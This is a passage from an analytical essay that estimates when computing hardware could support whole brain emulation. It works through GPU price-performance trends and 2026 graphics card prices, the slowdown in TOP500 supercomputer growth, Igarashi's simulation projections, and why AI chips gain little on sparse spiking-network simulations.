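Accounting choices also affect these rates. Without the inflation adjustment, the 49% would be 45%. The newer series counts only the chip's price, while an earlier Epoch AI comparison added each GPU's share of an eight-GPU server and used a producer price index instead of consumer prices. The newer series also lists Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made. An outside buyer would pay more, so the average price-performance looks better than it would at market prices.

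The number format makes a far larger difference than any of this. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reported that chips ran about ten times faster when they moved from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, circuits built to multiply small matrices. Chipmakers have since put most of their effort into such circuits. Between the P100 and the GB300, speed grew by very different amounts depending on the format. The speeds are from Epoch AI's hardware table, and dividing each gain in speed by 5.5, the factor by which the price rose, gives the gain per dollar.

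| Arithmetic | Gain in speed, 2016 to 2025 | Gain in speed per dollar | Implied decade time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 7 to 9 times | 1.3 to 1.6 times | 50 to 80 years |
| 16-bit (tensor cores in the GB300) | about 120 to 130 times | 22 to 24 times | about 7 years |
| Bit-operations | about 200 times | about 37 times | about 6 years |

Over nine years, the amount of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic a dollar buys on Nvidia's data-centre chips grew by at most 60%. For buyers who can use 16-bit matrix arithmetic, the amount of arithmetic per dollar grew more than twentyfold. Which kind a brain emulation project can use depends on the simulation, and this can change the growth rate more than any of the statistical choices above.

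Consumer graphics cards have been better value for 32-bit work, but their price-performance growth has slowed as well. The RTX 4090 came out in 2022 at $1,599 with a 32-bit speed of 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOPS, and the RTX 5090 came out in 2025 at $1,999 with 1.05 × 10¹⁴. Both delivered about 52 gigaFLOPS per dollar at launch. After adjusting for inflation, the newer card is slightly better value, but growth of 33% a year would have improved price-performance by around 90%.

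### From a graphics card to a date

The RTX 5090 can serve as the starting point for a new forecast. Makers calculate peak 32-bit speed by assuming that every core does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick:

2 × 21,760 cores × 2.41 × 10⁹ ticks per second ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS

The price is harder to determine because graphics card prices have risen so quickly in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that the RTX 5090 cost about $2,500 in the United States in November 2025 and over $3,500 a few months later. By August 2026 the best price had reached $4,288, according to *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Bendle, 2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) surveyed the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries and found that prices had risen 35% in three months. A summary on the Chinese gaming site 3DM, *Hardware Unboxed：显卡低价库存三个月平均涨约35%* (2026), lists the survey's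 American prices for the RTX 5090 as $6,890 in September and $9,400 in October.

At $9,400 a card, $1 million buys 106 cards, but not the computers to house them. The cards have a combined peak of about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. The electrophysiological requirement of 10²² FLOPS is 5.95 orders of magnitude higher. The table gives the resulting dates, counted from late October 2026 and rounded down to whole years, and what the dates would be if the card still sold at its launch price.

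| Price of an RTX 5090 | Tenfold steps needed | Date at the Roadmap's commodity rate (6.36 years per step) | Date at the 2006–2021 rate for 32-bit GPUs (8.17 years per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,400 (October 2026) | 5.95 | 2064 | 2075 |
| $1,999 (launch) | 5.28 | 2060 | 2069 |

The growth rate changes the date by about ten years, and the price changes it by four to six. The price rise between August and October alone delayed the date by two to three years. Starting from the RTX 5080 instead of the 5090 makes each date in the top row two or three years earlier, because the 5080 is a little over half as fast but cost less than a quarter as much in the October survey, at $2,200. That was still more than twice its $999 launch price (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*).

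The weight to give the 2026 prices depends on how long they last. The Next Web reports that Asus and Gigabyte, two large makers of graphics cards, raised prices in January, blaming a shortage of memory chips, and have raised them again since. If the shortage ends, the launch-price row is the better guide. But a forecaster who dismisses every period of high prices as temporary will overestimate how fast price-performance grows.

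The 2064 date is close to the Roadmap's 2068, but this is weak support for the commodity forecast. The forecast implies about 3 gigaFLOPS per dollar in late 2026, and the RTX 5090 delivers about 11 even at its October price, but most of that advantage comes from the one-time switch from ordinary processors to GPUs. Price-performance among GPUs has grown much less. In a 2008 footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned a consumer GPU price of around $0.2 per gigaFLOPS, or 5 gigaFLOPS per dollar. The RTX 5090 was about ten times better value than that at launch and is only about twice as good now. Adjusting for inflation since 2008 would raise both multiples by roughly half.

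Using the 49% rate for AI chips instead would give a date of 2061 at October prices, but only if the simulation benefits from the low-precision arithmetic behind that rate. At the other extreme, the 32-bit rate implied by the P100 and the GB300 would put the date in the 24th century or later. This result shows how poorly the method works when the measured growth rate is close to zero. It is not a credible forecast, since it projects a comparison of two products across three hundred years.

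### Whether the growth can continue

Each of these dates depends on five or six more tenfold improvements, and physical limits may prevent some of them. Sandberg and Bostrom expected exponential growth in computing to break down eventually, and named heat, the speed of light and the limits of molecular building materials as the first problems. Heat is the most immediate because packing more active transistors into the same space makes a chip hotter unless each uses less energy, the same problem that ended Dennard scaling. Spreading the machine out makes it easier to cool, but signals then take longer to cross it.

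The Roadmap cites a 2004 study by DeBenedictis, which estimated that the most powerful "end game" machines built with the existing technology would reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOPS. It also estimated that each dollar of annual cost, including purchase and running costs, could eventually buy 5 to 8 teraFLOPS. At that price, an electrophysiological emulation would cost between $1.25 billion and $2 billion a year. An RTX 5090 bought for $9,400 and used for five years provides about 0.056 teraFLOPS per dollar of annual cost, before electricity. If the estimate is about right, today's technology can provide roughly two of the six further tenfold improvements needed for a $1 million electrophysiological emulation.

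The estimate is more than twenty years old and could be much too low. But it would have to be too low by a factor of thousands for the $1 million dates to be achievable with conventional chips, so those dates depend on a replacement for such chips.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought a replacement was reasonably likely. Computers had already gone from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and performance per dollar had kept rising through each change. Data collected by the economist William Nordhaus show it growing tenfold about every 5.6 years since around 1940, after a long period in which it hardly grew. The industry also has a lot of money at stake and can afford to spend heavily on the next technology. The Roadmap lists candidates including superconducting circuits, optical computing and reversible logic, which in principle avoids much of the heat that ordinary logic produces.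 In 2008, the best reversible circuits still gave off about a hundred times more heat than the theoretical minimum.

The historical record is good evidence that price-performance can keep growing after one technology ends. It is weaker evidence about the rate, because the time taken for a tenfold increase varies by a factor of more than two, and a forecast spanning six such increases is very sensitive to that variation. The record also contains only a few replacements, and each new technology was already working in real machines when it took over. None of the Roadmap's candidates has displaced silicon in ordinary computers in the 18 years since it was published.

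Growth might also slow for economic reasons well before it reaches a physical limit, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought this more likely. Fast growth depends on customers replacing their machines often, which pays for the next generation of factories. It would slow if demand weakened, factories became too expensive, or software became efficient enough to run well on old machines. They saw a lot of untapped demand at the time, since only about 15% of people owned a computer. They also worried that consumer computing might become less suited to emulation, for example by giving up processing power to save electricity. Demand has turned out to be enormous, but much of it is for AI, and the 32-bit figures above suggest that their worry about suitability was justified.

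Sandberg and Bostrom expected that if miniaturisation stalled, mass production would keep lowering prices, and price-performance would still grow exponentially but more slowly. They did not give a rate, but Bergal's estimate for 32-bit GPUs, a tenfold improvement every 14.7 years, is one measured example of slow growth. Starting from the 106 graphics cards of October 2026, that rate would lead to a $1 million machine for electrophysiological emulation in 2114.

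## Supercomputer performance and its slower growth

Forecasters can also ignore prices and extrapolate the speed of the world's largest computers to find the year when at least one will be fast enough for an emulation. This date is a better guide to when a government might fund a single demonstration than to when emulations will become cheap. It also tends to be earlier than a date based on prices, because the largest machines have become faster partly by using more chips, and therefore more electricity and money.

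### Speed and speed per dollar

A machine's speed is the speed a dollar buys multiplied by the number of dollars spent on it. If both grow exponentially, their growth rates add, which in decade times means

1/D(speed) = 1/D(speed per dollar) + 1/D(budget)

The speed of the fastest supercomputer rose about 390-fold between Roadrunner in 2008 and Fugaku in 2020, or tenfold every 4.6 years. But the price also rose tenfold, from about $100 million to about $1 billion, so speed per dollar rose only 39-fold, or tenfold every 7.5 years. Two rough prices aren't enough to establish a trend, although 7.5 years is close to what Epoch AI found for GPUs.

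Sandberg and Bostrom's supercomputer forecast uses a decade time of about 3.7 years, which fits the growth in the speed of the top machines from 1993 to 2008, but their formula applies it to speed per dollar. That works only if the price of a top machine stays the same. With a decade time of 7.5 years and the corrected starting price, $1 million would buy the processing for an electrophysiological emulation in 2075 instead of 2041. The 3.7-year decade time is better suited to forecasting when the biggest machine will be fast enough, regardless of its price.

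Electricity use has grown too. Roadrunner drew about 2.35 megawatts. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen that has been the world's fastest since June 2026, draws 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500. It is about 2,140 times as fast as Roadrunner and uses 18 times the power, so it does about 119 times as much computation per watt. On a logarithmic scale, more than a third of the speed gain came from using more power.

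### The TOP500 list and the Linpack test

Forecasts of this kind usually use data from the TOP500 list, which began as an exercise for a small conference in Germany in June 1993. Its compilers rank machines by High-Performance Linpack, a version of the linear-equations benchmark that Sandberg and Bostrom used. Solving n equations with n unknowns takes about (2/3)n³ operations by the standard method, and dividing that number by the running time gives the speed in FLOPS. The arithmetic must be accurate to 64 bits. Owners choose n and usually make it as large as memory allows.

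Linpack is an easy test for a large computer. Solving its n linear equations takes about n³ operations on n² coefficients, so the processors can reuse each number many times after fetching it from memory. LineShine scored 2.198 exaFLOPS on it, 80% of its peak performance.

Brain simulations run much less efficiently. When a simulated neuron spikes, the computer has to find its synapses, which affect cells scattered across memory, and do only a little arithmetic on each. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) simulated 86 billion simple spiking neurons and 100 trillion synapses on most of LineShine. Their program sustained 24.44 petaFLOPS, about 1.1% of the peak speed of the processors it used.

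The TOP500 compilers also publish results for a second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, in which most of the coefficients are zero and the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. LineShine leads that ranking too, but with only 22 petaFLOPS, close to the speed of the brain simulation. It is five times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but less than 1.4 times as fast on the second benchmark. If the speed of brain simulation depends on the same things as the second benchmark, Linpack scores greatly exaggerate how much the largest machines have improved at it since 2020.

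*Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* reaches a similar conclusion by modelling the hardware. According to that analysis, fast, large-scale simulation of brain tissue will be very difficult if future general-purpose chips keep the present balance between their parts, even if peak performance improves a lot. The paper proposes dedicated hardware as the remedy.

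### The slowdown

The speed of the fastest machine is the most common measure of progress, but a single new computer can change it abruptly. The speed of the 500th machine and the combined speed of all 500 change more smoothly. The table compares the first list with those of June 2013 and November 2026. The latest list's figures for combined speed and the 500th machine come from 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*.

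| Measure | June 1993 | June 2013 | November 2026 | Decade time, 1993–2013 | Decade time, 2013–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | 59.7 gigaFLOPS | 33.9 petaFLOPS | 2,198 petaFLOPS | 3.5 years | 7.4 years |
| 500th machine | 0.42 gigaFLOPS | 0.097 petaFLOPS | 2.86 petaFLOPS | 3.7 years | 9.1 years |
| All 500 combined | 1.2 teraFLOPS | 223 petaFLOPS | 19,570 petaFLOPS | 3.8 years | 6.9 years |

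By all three measures, a tenfold increase in performance now takes roughly twice as long as it did before 2013. Annual growth in speed fell from about 94% to 37% for the fastest machine and from about 85% to 29% for the 500th fastest.

The growth rate for the fastest machine depends on where the measurement starts. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* gives the speed of Sunway TaihuLight, an earlier Chinese leader, as 93.0 petaFLOPS. Counting from June 2016, when TaihuLight first topped the list, to November 2026 gives a decade time of 7.6 years. Counting from November 2017, when it last topped the list, gives 6.6 years, which is still much longer than 3.7 years.

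Growth slowed first for the 500th-ranked machine. Its performance took about 3.5 years to grow tenfold up to 2008 and 4.9 years between 2008 and 2013, while the fastest machine kept its earlier pace until 2013. A plausible reason is that buyers near the bottom of the list had fairly fixed budgets, so slower progress in chips affected them sooner. Governments competing for first place could compensate by buying more chips.

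Growth at the bottom of the list has recently slowed even more. The 500th machine reached 2.13 petaFLOPS in June 2024, and its speed has since grown at a rate of tenfold every 19 years or so. Over the same period, the combined speed of all 500 machines grew at a rate of tenfold every 6.4 years, largely because of a few huge new machines. Five computers now provide 38% of the total.

Changes over six months are too erratic to extrapolate. The total rose 25% between November 2025 and June 2026, and LineShine accounted for well over half of the increase. In the following six months it rose only 4.4%.

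### Why the list has slowed, and what it leaves out

Growth has slowed partly because each new generation of chips now brings a smaller gain in speed per watt and per dollar. Until 2013 the top machines improved faster than their chips because they also grew larger, but each further increase in size needs more electricity and a bigger budget. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, uses about as much electricity as Fugaku and is four times as fast, so nearly all of its advantage comes from better technology. Another 18-fold increase in power use, like the one between Roadrunner and LineShine, would result in a 760-megawatt computer. Money is less of an obstacle than it once was, at least for governments. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy has a $1 billion deal with the chipmaker AMD for two machines.

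Demand for AI is another cause. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that only 27 new systems entered the November 2026 list, the lowest turnover in its history. The list's organisers said that growth had moved to "AI factories", and from machines built for the hardest single problems to machines built for large volumes of work. In *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, Shilov (2026) also says that AI data centres are absorbing new hardware.

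Many of those data centres never appear on the list because owners must submit their own results. Epoch AI, cited by 翁, estimates that the AI computers now in use are equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that the amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Microsoft's Eagle, an AI cluster on the list, scored 561 petaFLOPS with 14,400 H100s, or about 39 teraFLOPS per chip. At that rate, 15 million H100s would reach nearly 600 exaFLOPS, about 30 times the list's combined total.

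That comparison is generous, because newer AI chips contribute to the total through low-precision arithmetic and may be much weaker at the 64-bit arithmetic that Linpack requires. The chips are also spread across many data centres, and an emulation would need them in one place with fast links between them. Even so, the list understates how much computing power exists, and probably how fast it is growing.

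China's machines are missing from the list for other reasons. Before LineShine appeared, *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* reported that China had submitted no new supercomputer since 2016, and concluded that the list dramatically understated what the country had. Some of the apparent slowdown at the top of the list may therefore be due to these omissions. Missing machines explain the slowdown at the bottom less convincingly. Leaving out fast machines lowers the speed needed for 500th place, but the number left out would have to keep growing to halve the growth rate for 13 years.

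### Dates from the largest machine

LineShine's Linpack speed already exceeds the 10¹⁸ FLOPS that the Roadmap gives for a spiking network. An electrophysiological emulation needs 10²² FLOPS, which is about 4,500 times LineShine's speed, or 3.66 tenfold increases. The table counts from November 2026 and rounds down to whole years.

| Growth rate taken from | Decade time | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
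| The Roadmap's supercomputer trend, 1993–2008 | 3.7 years | 13.5 years | 2040 |
| All 500 machines combined, since 2013 | 6.9 years | 25 years | 2052 |
| Fastest machine, since 2013 | 7.4 years | 27 years | 2053 |
| 500th machine, since 2013 | 9.1 years | 33 years | 2060 |

A forecaster in June 2008 who extrapolated from Roadrunner's speed at the old growth rate would have expected a 10²² FLOPS machine in 2034 and nearly 100 exaFLOPS by November 2026. LineShine is about 44 times slower than that 2026 forecast. Even if growth returned to its old rate tomorrow, the slowdown so far would delay the 10²² FLOPS machine by six years. If the fastest machine's speed kept growing at its current rate, the delay would be nearly 20 years.

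The later dates still assume that machines can keep getting larger as well as more efficient. At LineShine's efficiency, a 10²² FLOPS computer would draw about 190 gigawatts, roughly the output of 190 large nuclear reactors. If power stayed at 42 megawatts, the whole gain would have to come from efficiency. From Roadrunner to LineShine, performance per watt grew tenfold every 8.7 years. At that rate, a 10²² FLOPS computer would arrive in 2058.

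All these dates also assume that an emulation runs as efficiently as Linpack. The Roadmap's requirement counts operations that the simulation performs, so sustained performance is the fairer comparison. Feng and colleagues achieved 24.44 petaFLOPS, which would have to grow tenfold 5.6 times to meet the requirement. At 7.4 years per tenfold increase, that would happen in about 2068. A detailed neuron model might use the processors better than Feng and colleagues' simple one because it does more arithmetic for each spike. Better software or a different chip design could also recover some of the lost performance.

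### Igarashi's projection

*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (Igarashi, 2025, *Neuroscience Research*), a more recent forecast, combines technological trends in supercomputers with those in three areas of neuroscience: the classification of cell types, connectomics (the mapping of the brain's wiring) and large-scale measurements of neural activity. Jun Igarashi works at RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that runs Fugaku.

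From these trends he estimated that researchers could first simulate a whole mouse brain at the level of individual cells around 2034, and that of a marmoset, a small monkey, around 2044. A human brain simulation would probably come later. He attributed the lack of one so far to insufficient computing power and insufficient data about the brain. The simulations in these estimates would not need to reproduce any particular animal's memories.

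A simulation based on measured data needs progress in all four fields, so the slowest should determine the date. A run on Fugaku, announced in November 2025, helps to show whether hardware is likely to be the slowest. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues simulated a whole mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, says the model covered 86 connected brain regions. Its neurons were biophysical models, which represent the cell's electrical behaviour in some detail. The simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, about 92% of the machine, and reached an estimated 7.31 petaFLOPS, or 1.5% of those nodes' peak. Igarashi co-authored the study, according to University of Electro-Communications (2025), so the run is not an independent test of his views, but its size and speed can still be compared with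 his dates.

A whole mouse brain has around 70 million neurons, according to *Deploying and Optimizing Embodied Simulations of Large-Scale Spiking Neural Networks*, nearly eight times as many as the Fugaku model. If the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating the whole brain at the same pace would take a machine with about 3.4 exaFLOPS on Linpack. That is 1.6 times LineShine's speed, and if performance keeps growing tenfold every 7.4 years, such a machine would arrive in 2028.

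Scaling by synapses instead of neurons gives a later date. The Roadmap's figures imply about 10¹² synapses in a mouse brain, 38 times as many as in the Fugaku model. If the computing power needed grows in proportion to the number of synapses, a mouse emulation would need about 17 exaFLOPS, and a machine that fast would arrive in 2033. Computing power could then determine the date of a mouse emulation. If the need grows with the number of neurons instead, the hardware will be ready about six years before the brain data, and the data will determine the date. In either case, a requirement to run in real time could delay the hardware.

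A marmoset has about nine times as many neurons as a mouse, and at the current rate of growth supercomputers would need about seven years to make up that difference. Igarashi allows ten years, which suggests that he expects hardware to grow more slowly or that something other than computing speed determines the marmoset date. A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, a difference that would take 23 years to make up. Counting from the 2034 mouse date, that gives 2057, which is consistent with his projection of "later than 2044".

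The history of large simulations suggests more clearly that data is the limiting factor. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), researchers had before 2008 simulated 8 million neurons with about 50 billion synapses on an IBM BlueGene/L supercomputer. In 2012 the Japanese K computer ran a network of 64 million neurons, nearly as many as a mouse brain has. Each simulated second took up to ten minutes. The 2025 Fugaku model has about as many neurons as the BlueGene/L model and fewer synapses. Most of the extra computing power went into making each neuron more realistic.

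In 2019, *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* predicted that exascale computers would make realistic spiking simulations of the whole human brain possible in the 2020s. The run on LineShine has reached the human number of neurons, and by that measure alone it has already met Igarashi's milestone for a human brain simulation. However, the available data limit its realism. Feng and colleagues inferred the connections between regions from MRI scans and drew the individual synapses at random. They also kept synaptic strengths fixed, because there was too little biological evidence to set the rules of learning across a whole brain.

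The Fugaku model has a similar weakness. GeekWire quotes a warning that biological realism would take "much more experimental data production and model building work". Connectomics and activity measurements are therefore more likely than supercomputers to determine the marmoset and human dates, and perhaps the mouse date.

Neuroscientists expect full emulation to come much later than the simulations Igarashi projects. In the survey *What are memories made of?*, the median respondent gave even odds of a mouse emulation by about 2065 and a human one by about 2125. The mouse date is 31 years later than Igarashi's. By comparison, increasing the supercomputer decade time from 3.7 to 9.1 years delays the synapse-based hardware date for a mouse by only five years, from 2030 to 2035.

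## Whether the gains of AI chips carry over to brain simulation

Price-performance series use a chip's peak speed, the rate at which it could do arithmetic if all its circuits were busy, but brain simulations reach only a small fraction of that speed. The runs on LineShine and Fugaku described above, both on general-purpose processors, reached 1.1% and 1.5% of peak. AI chips have far higher peak speeds, but most of the extra speed comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply matrices, which a simulation may not be able to use.

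### What the advertised speed consists of

Nvidia's H100 is an AI chip from 2022. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, its general-purpose units peak at 67 teraFLOPS (67 × 10¹² operations per second) on 32-bit numbers and roughly 130 on 16-bit numbers. Its tensor cores, which are circuits for matrix operations, reach about 1,000 on 16-bit numbers. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers therefore roughly doubles the chip's peak speed, and using the tensor cores multiplies it by nearly eight more.

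AI models suit these circuits because each layer of a neural network is a filled grid of connection strengths, and the model applies the same grid to many words or many users' requests at once. The chip can therefore fetch part of the grid from memory once and use it many times.

The next table compares the P100 and the GB300, the two Nvidia data-centre chips whose prices and speeds appeared earlier. Speeds are in teraFLOPS and come from Nvidia's specifications. The last column divides each gain by the rise in price.

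| | P100 (2016) | GB300 (2025) | Gain | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (P100 = 1) | 1 | 5.5 | | |
| 64-bit, general units | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0.25 times | 0.04 times |
| 32-bit, general units | 10.6 | about 80 | 7.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 16-bit, fastest units | 21 | 2,500 | about 120 times | about 22 times |
| 4-bit, matrix units | none | 15,000 | | |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 0.73 | 8 | 11 times | 2 times |

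The GB300's fastest mode, 15 petaFLOPS on 4-bit numbers, is nearly 190 times as fast as its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. But four bits can represent only 16 values, which is far too coarse for a neuron's voltage. At 64 bits, the precision Linpack requires, the GB300 is slower than a chip nine years older. Nvidia reversed part of this decline in Rubin, its 2026 generation, which it lists at 33 teraFLOPS at 64 bits and 130 at 32 bits. The H100 offered 34 and 67, so in four years 32-bit speed has nearly doubled while 64-bit speed has barely changed.

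Slower 64-bit arithmetic probably matters little for simple spiking models. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a standard model of a small patch of cortex with 32-bit numbers, and the output stayed accurate when they stored synaptic strengths in 16 bits. Learning is harder to simulate with 16-bit numbers, because a tiny change added to a much larger number can be lost in rounding.

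Shorter numbers do save memory in a simulation, but less than one might expect. Each synapse's record also has to identify the neuron it connects to, and with billions of neurons that label cannot be shortened. By the memo's calculation, moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers shrinks the record from 16 bytes to 10.

### Why synapses leave most of a chip idle

The brain's wiring is a poor fit for matrix circuits because most pairs of neurons aren't connected. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, a matrix with one cell for every pair of neurons would have about 43 million empty cells for each synapse.

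Nearby neurons connect more often than distant ones. The cortex model that Schöfmann and colleagues used represents the tissue under one square millimetre of surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, so roughly 5% of the possible pairs are connected. Even at this density, a matrix circuit would do about twenty multiplications for each actual connection, which more than cancels a 15-fold advantage in speed. Most of the multiplications for actual connections would also be by zero, since only about 25 of the 77,000 neurons spike in any tenth of a millisecond.

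That leaves the general-purpose units, which spend most of their time waiting for data. The memo's example uses the Tsodyks–Markram model of a synapse, in which each spike depletes a pool of resources that then recovers. Three changing numbers describe each synapse. Moving them forward by one time step takes about 8 operations and requires the chip to read 16 bytes:

8 operations / 16 bytes = 0.5 operations per byte

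An H100 can read about 3 terabytes per second. To keep its general-purpose units busy at 32 bits, each byte would have to supply enough work for

(67 × 10¹²) / (3 × 10¹²) ≈ 22 operations

The simulation performs 0.5 operations per byte read from memory, so it reaches about 1.5 teraFLOPS, which is 2% of the chip's general-purpose peak and 0.15% of the speed of its tensor cores. Writing the updated numbers back to memory would lower both percentages.

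Updating every synapse in a whole human brain ten thousand times a second takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS. Judging by the H100's 32-bit peak alone, about 209,000 chips would be enough. But the same updates require reading 27 million terabytes per second, which takes about nine million chips. At the memo's rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $18 million an hour instead of roughly $420,000.

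This 43-fold gap would delay the hardware date by about 1.6 decade times, or 13 years at the growth rate for 32-bit GPUs. The delay would be larger if memory bandwidth keeps improving more slowly than arithmetic, a problem engineers call the memory wall. Zanichelli and colleagues cite two-year growth of about 3 times for peak computing speed, 1.6 times for memory bandwidth and 1.4 times for the links between chips. The decade times at those rates are 4.2, 9.8 and 13.7 years.

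These rates are for hardware speed and leave out price. In the nine years between the P100 and the GB300, memory bandwidth per dollar only doubled, which is a tenfold gain every 30 years, while 16-bit matrix arithmetic per dollar grew by a factor of 22. A simulation that depended entirely on memory bandwidth would have gained just the factor of two. However, two chips don't establish a trend, and the GB300's price includes the cost of matrix circuits that the simulation can't use.

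### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

The estimate of nine million chips assumes a clock-driven simulation, which updates everything at every tick of a fixed clock. Most of these updates are unnecessary. A synapse whose neuron fires once a second receives one spike every ten thousand ticks, and between spikes its state only drifts back towards rest.

An event-driven simulation leaves the synapse alone until a spike arrives, then works out what happened in the meantime. This is possible because the drift follows a known curve. If a quantity x decays towards zero with time constant τ, its value after a silence of length Δt is

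x(t + Δt) = x(t) · e^(−Δt/τ)

One calculation replaces thousands of small steps. It takes about 100 operations, compared with 8 for a single step, because it involves computing exponentials. But at one spike per second, the synapse needs 100 operations per second instead of 80,000, an 800-fold reduction.

The whole simulation saves much less because the memo assumes neurons with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, whose ion channels change continuously and must still be updated at every tick. The figures in the table are all in FLOPS and assume an average of one spike per neuron per second.

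| | Clock-driven | Event-driven | Event-driven, with threefold overhead for synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Neurons | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Total | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ |

The total falls about 40-fold. Neurons go from 2% of the arithmetic to most of it, so making synapses any cheaper would hardly help.

This accounting comes from an appendix that, according to the memo's author, is mostly the work of Claude, an AI model. The multiplications are right. Readers can check the 100 operations, which the appendix itemises as three exponential decays at about 25 operations each and some 18 smaller steps, but no published source gives a count to compare with. The biggest unknown, according to the appendix, is the overhead of sending spikes between GPUs.

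Its claim that memory bandwidth stops being a constraint looks too optimistic. For each spike, the computer must read and rewrite about 64 bytes at every synapse the spike reaches. At one spike per second, the whole brain would need about 11,000 terabytes per second. The synapses are scattered across memory, and by the appendix's estimate such access would reach only 10–30% of the advertised bandwidth. Handling the traffic would therefore take 12,000 to 36,000 H100s, compared with about 5,200 for the arithmetic. The upper figure roughly equals the number of chips needed to hold the model, and it would triple at three spikes per second.

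The appendix leaves out the memory traffic from reading each neuron's state. A neuron with five compartments and four 32-bit variables per compartment takes up 80 bytes, and reading this for 86 billion neurons ten thousand times a second would use the memory bandwidth of another 23,000 H100s. A simulator can reduce this traffic by advancing each neuron several time steps per read, because spikes take time to travel and any sent during those steps will arrive only after them.

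Even with these additions, event-driven simulation needs tens of thousands of chips instead of the millions the clock-driven version needed, which is a strong argument against the most pessimistic estimates. But Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the saving shrinks in large, dense networks with high firing rates, because tracking so many events also takes computation. They add that most software for simulating brains on GPUs still doesn't support event-driven simulation well. Some models of learning also track calcium inside each synapse continuously, which requires some of the regular updating that event-driven simulation otherwise avoids.

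The 40-fold reduction applies to a requirement calculated from equations. Many existing simulators already include it, so applying it to their measured speeds would count it twice. The program by Schöfmann and colleagues, for example, updates its neurons at every time step but updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it.

### What simulators reach in practice

The square-millimetre cortex model has become a standard test, so researchers have run the same network on very different hardware. Schöfmann and colleagues collected the best published results.

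| Hardware | Year | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, a machine designed for spiking networks | 2019 | 1.0 |
| Two servers with ordinary AMD processors | 2022 | 1.9 |
| One Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card | 2023 | 3.7 |
| 35 boards with reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) | 2023 | 20 |
| One newer FPGA | 2024 | 1.3 |
| Four Graphcore IPUs, a type of AI chip | 2026 | 22.7 |

The graphics card outperforms the two servers but uses very little of its speed. The network produces about a billion synaptic events per simulated second, where one event is one spike reaching one synapse. If each event takes ten operations and each neuron takes another ten at every time step, a simulated second takes about 17 billion operations. The card finishes them in 0.27 seconds, a rate of 64 gigaFLOPS, which is less than 0.1% of its 32-bit peak. The network is probably too small to occupy the whole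 card, so a larger one might use more of its speed.

Graphcore's chips, called IPUs, are faster because each core has its own small memory, which it can read quickly in any order, so scattered synapses cause little delay. Hardware designed for AI can therefore suit brain simulation very well, but the advantage here doesn't come from matrix arithmetic. Going from four IPUs to eight reduced the speed from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time.

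Memory of this kind takes up a lot of silicon. The model's 300 million synapses needed at least four IPUs, and at that density a human brain would need more than two million. Cerebras's wafer-sized chips also place memory beside the cores. Schöfmann and colleagues designed their method to work on any hardware of this type but tested it only on IPUs.

Neuromorphic chips, which copy some features of neurons, handle spikes efficiently but restrict which models they can run. SpiNNaker's designers planned for time steps of one millisecond, and when the cortex model ran on it with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it was at first 20 times slower than real time. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth limit the precision of synaptic strengths and the kinds of neuron a user can simulate. BrainScaleS-2, which uses analogue circuits, has 131,072 synapses per chip, so the square millimetre of cortex would need over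 2,000 chips. Researchers might accept such limits if they knew exactly which model they wanted, but ordinary programmable chips are safer while they are still trying out models.

Larger networks must run on many chips, and performance then drops sharply. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex on 32 Nvidia V100 GPUs, one area per chip. The model has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, 80 times as many synapses as the square-millimetre model, and it ran about 15 times slower than real time. Performance per chip was about one twentieth of the RTX 4090's, although both chips have memory bandwidth of around one terabyte per second. The two networks differ in activity, but Golosio and colleagues identify the exchange of spikes between machines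 as the main bottleneck in simulations of this kind.

### The Fudan simulation

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. They estimated the connections between regions from brain scans of one of the paper's authors.

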